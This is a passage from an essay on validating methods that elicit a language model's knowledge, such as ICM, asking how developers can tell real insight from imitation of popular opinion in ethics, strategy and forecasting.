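Ethics makes this worse, because nearly everyone agrees on the easy cases. A developer could train a model on thousands of them, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. But "say what is right" and "say what most people think is right" give the same answer in all of these cases, so the model can't learn from them which rule the developer wants. The rules give different answers only where most people are wrong, and the developer may well be wrong in those cases too.

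The methods were also too confident about questions with no agreed answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with claims about what governments should do, the methods gave similarly confident verdicts on both. Combining several methods helped somewhat, but no combination worked reliably. The tests didn't cover weak-to-strong training, and some of the mixtures were artificial. Still, a real adviser would often face questions that combine facts with disputed values.

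### Telling insight from imitation

Suppose a developer uses one of these methods and gets the answer, with 90% confidence, that a popular trade policy is a mistake. The answer may reflect a pattern in the history of trade that economists have overlooked, or it may repeat a view common among newspaper columnists. The model could give the same answer in both cases, with equally good reasons. The developer can't use the share of the gap recovered to tell the two cases apart, because calculating it requires the correct answers.

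When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM's published code on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They could see when this happened because they had the correct labels. Someone using ICM on questions without known answers wouldn't know when to stop, or that anything had gone wrong.

One reply is to test a method on questions that nobody can answer yet but that will have an answer soon. The developer would ask the model what will happen and, separately, what experts would predict, then wait for the outcomes. The most useful questions are those on which the two predictions differ, because a model that only imitated experts would have no advantage there. Suppose the model and the experts disagree on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right on 70 of those. Its overall accuracy is only four percentage points higher than the experts'.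 But if it were no better than they are, you would expect it to be right on about 50 of the 100, and getting 70 right by luck would be extremely unlikely.

Experiments can provide these answers within hours. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of AI experiments proposed in their study. On their measure, the models' average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. It can't fall below about 0.21, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different results. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test whether the models could predict results that would surprise experts, but a developer could do so with the same experiments.

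Developers could use old texts to test an elicitation method on questions that take longer to settle. They could pretrain a model only on writing from before 1900, apply the method, and see whether the model rejected any scientific beliefs that were popular then and are now known to be false. If the model mostly repeated the respectable opinion of 1900, they would have a reason to distrust the method today. But there is much less text from before 1900 than modern models are trained on, so a failure might only show that the model was weak.

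Such a test would also be harder than the questions about common misconceptions that ICM did well on. People have written many corrections of those misconceptions, so a modern base model's training data probably includes both the mistake and the right answer. ICM's 90.9% therefore shows that a method can pick a well-documented truth over a popular error, but not that it can find a truth nobody has written down.

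Passing all of these tests would be good evidence that the method works on factual questions in strategy, such as how a competitor will react to a price cut. It would be weaker evidence that the method can identify the best plan, since nobody sees how the rejected plans would have turned out. For ethics, it would show only that the method can separate truth from opinion on factual questions. The model may not represent moral truth separately from moral opinion, and philosophers disagree about whether the two differ.

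Someone who thinks good moral judgment is what people would accept on reflection might not mind this. Qiu and colleagues point out that searching for coherent answers resembles the search for reflective equilibrium. A model could compare far more cases than a person can, and might find contradictions in ordinary morality that nobody has noticed. But when several moral outlooks are equally consistent, these methods select the one to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability, which will usually be the one closest to what people already write.
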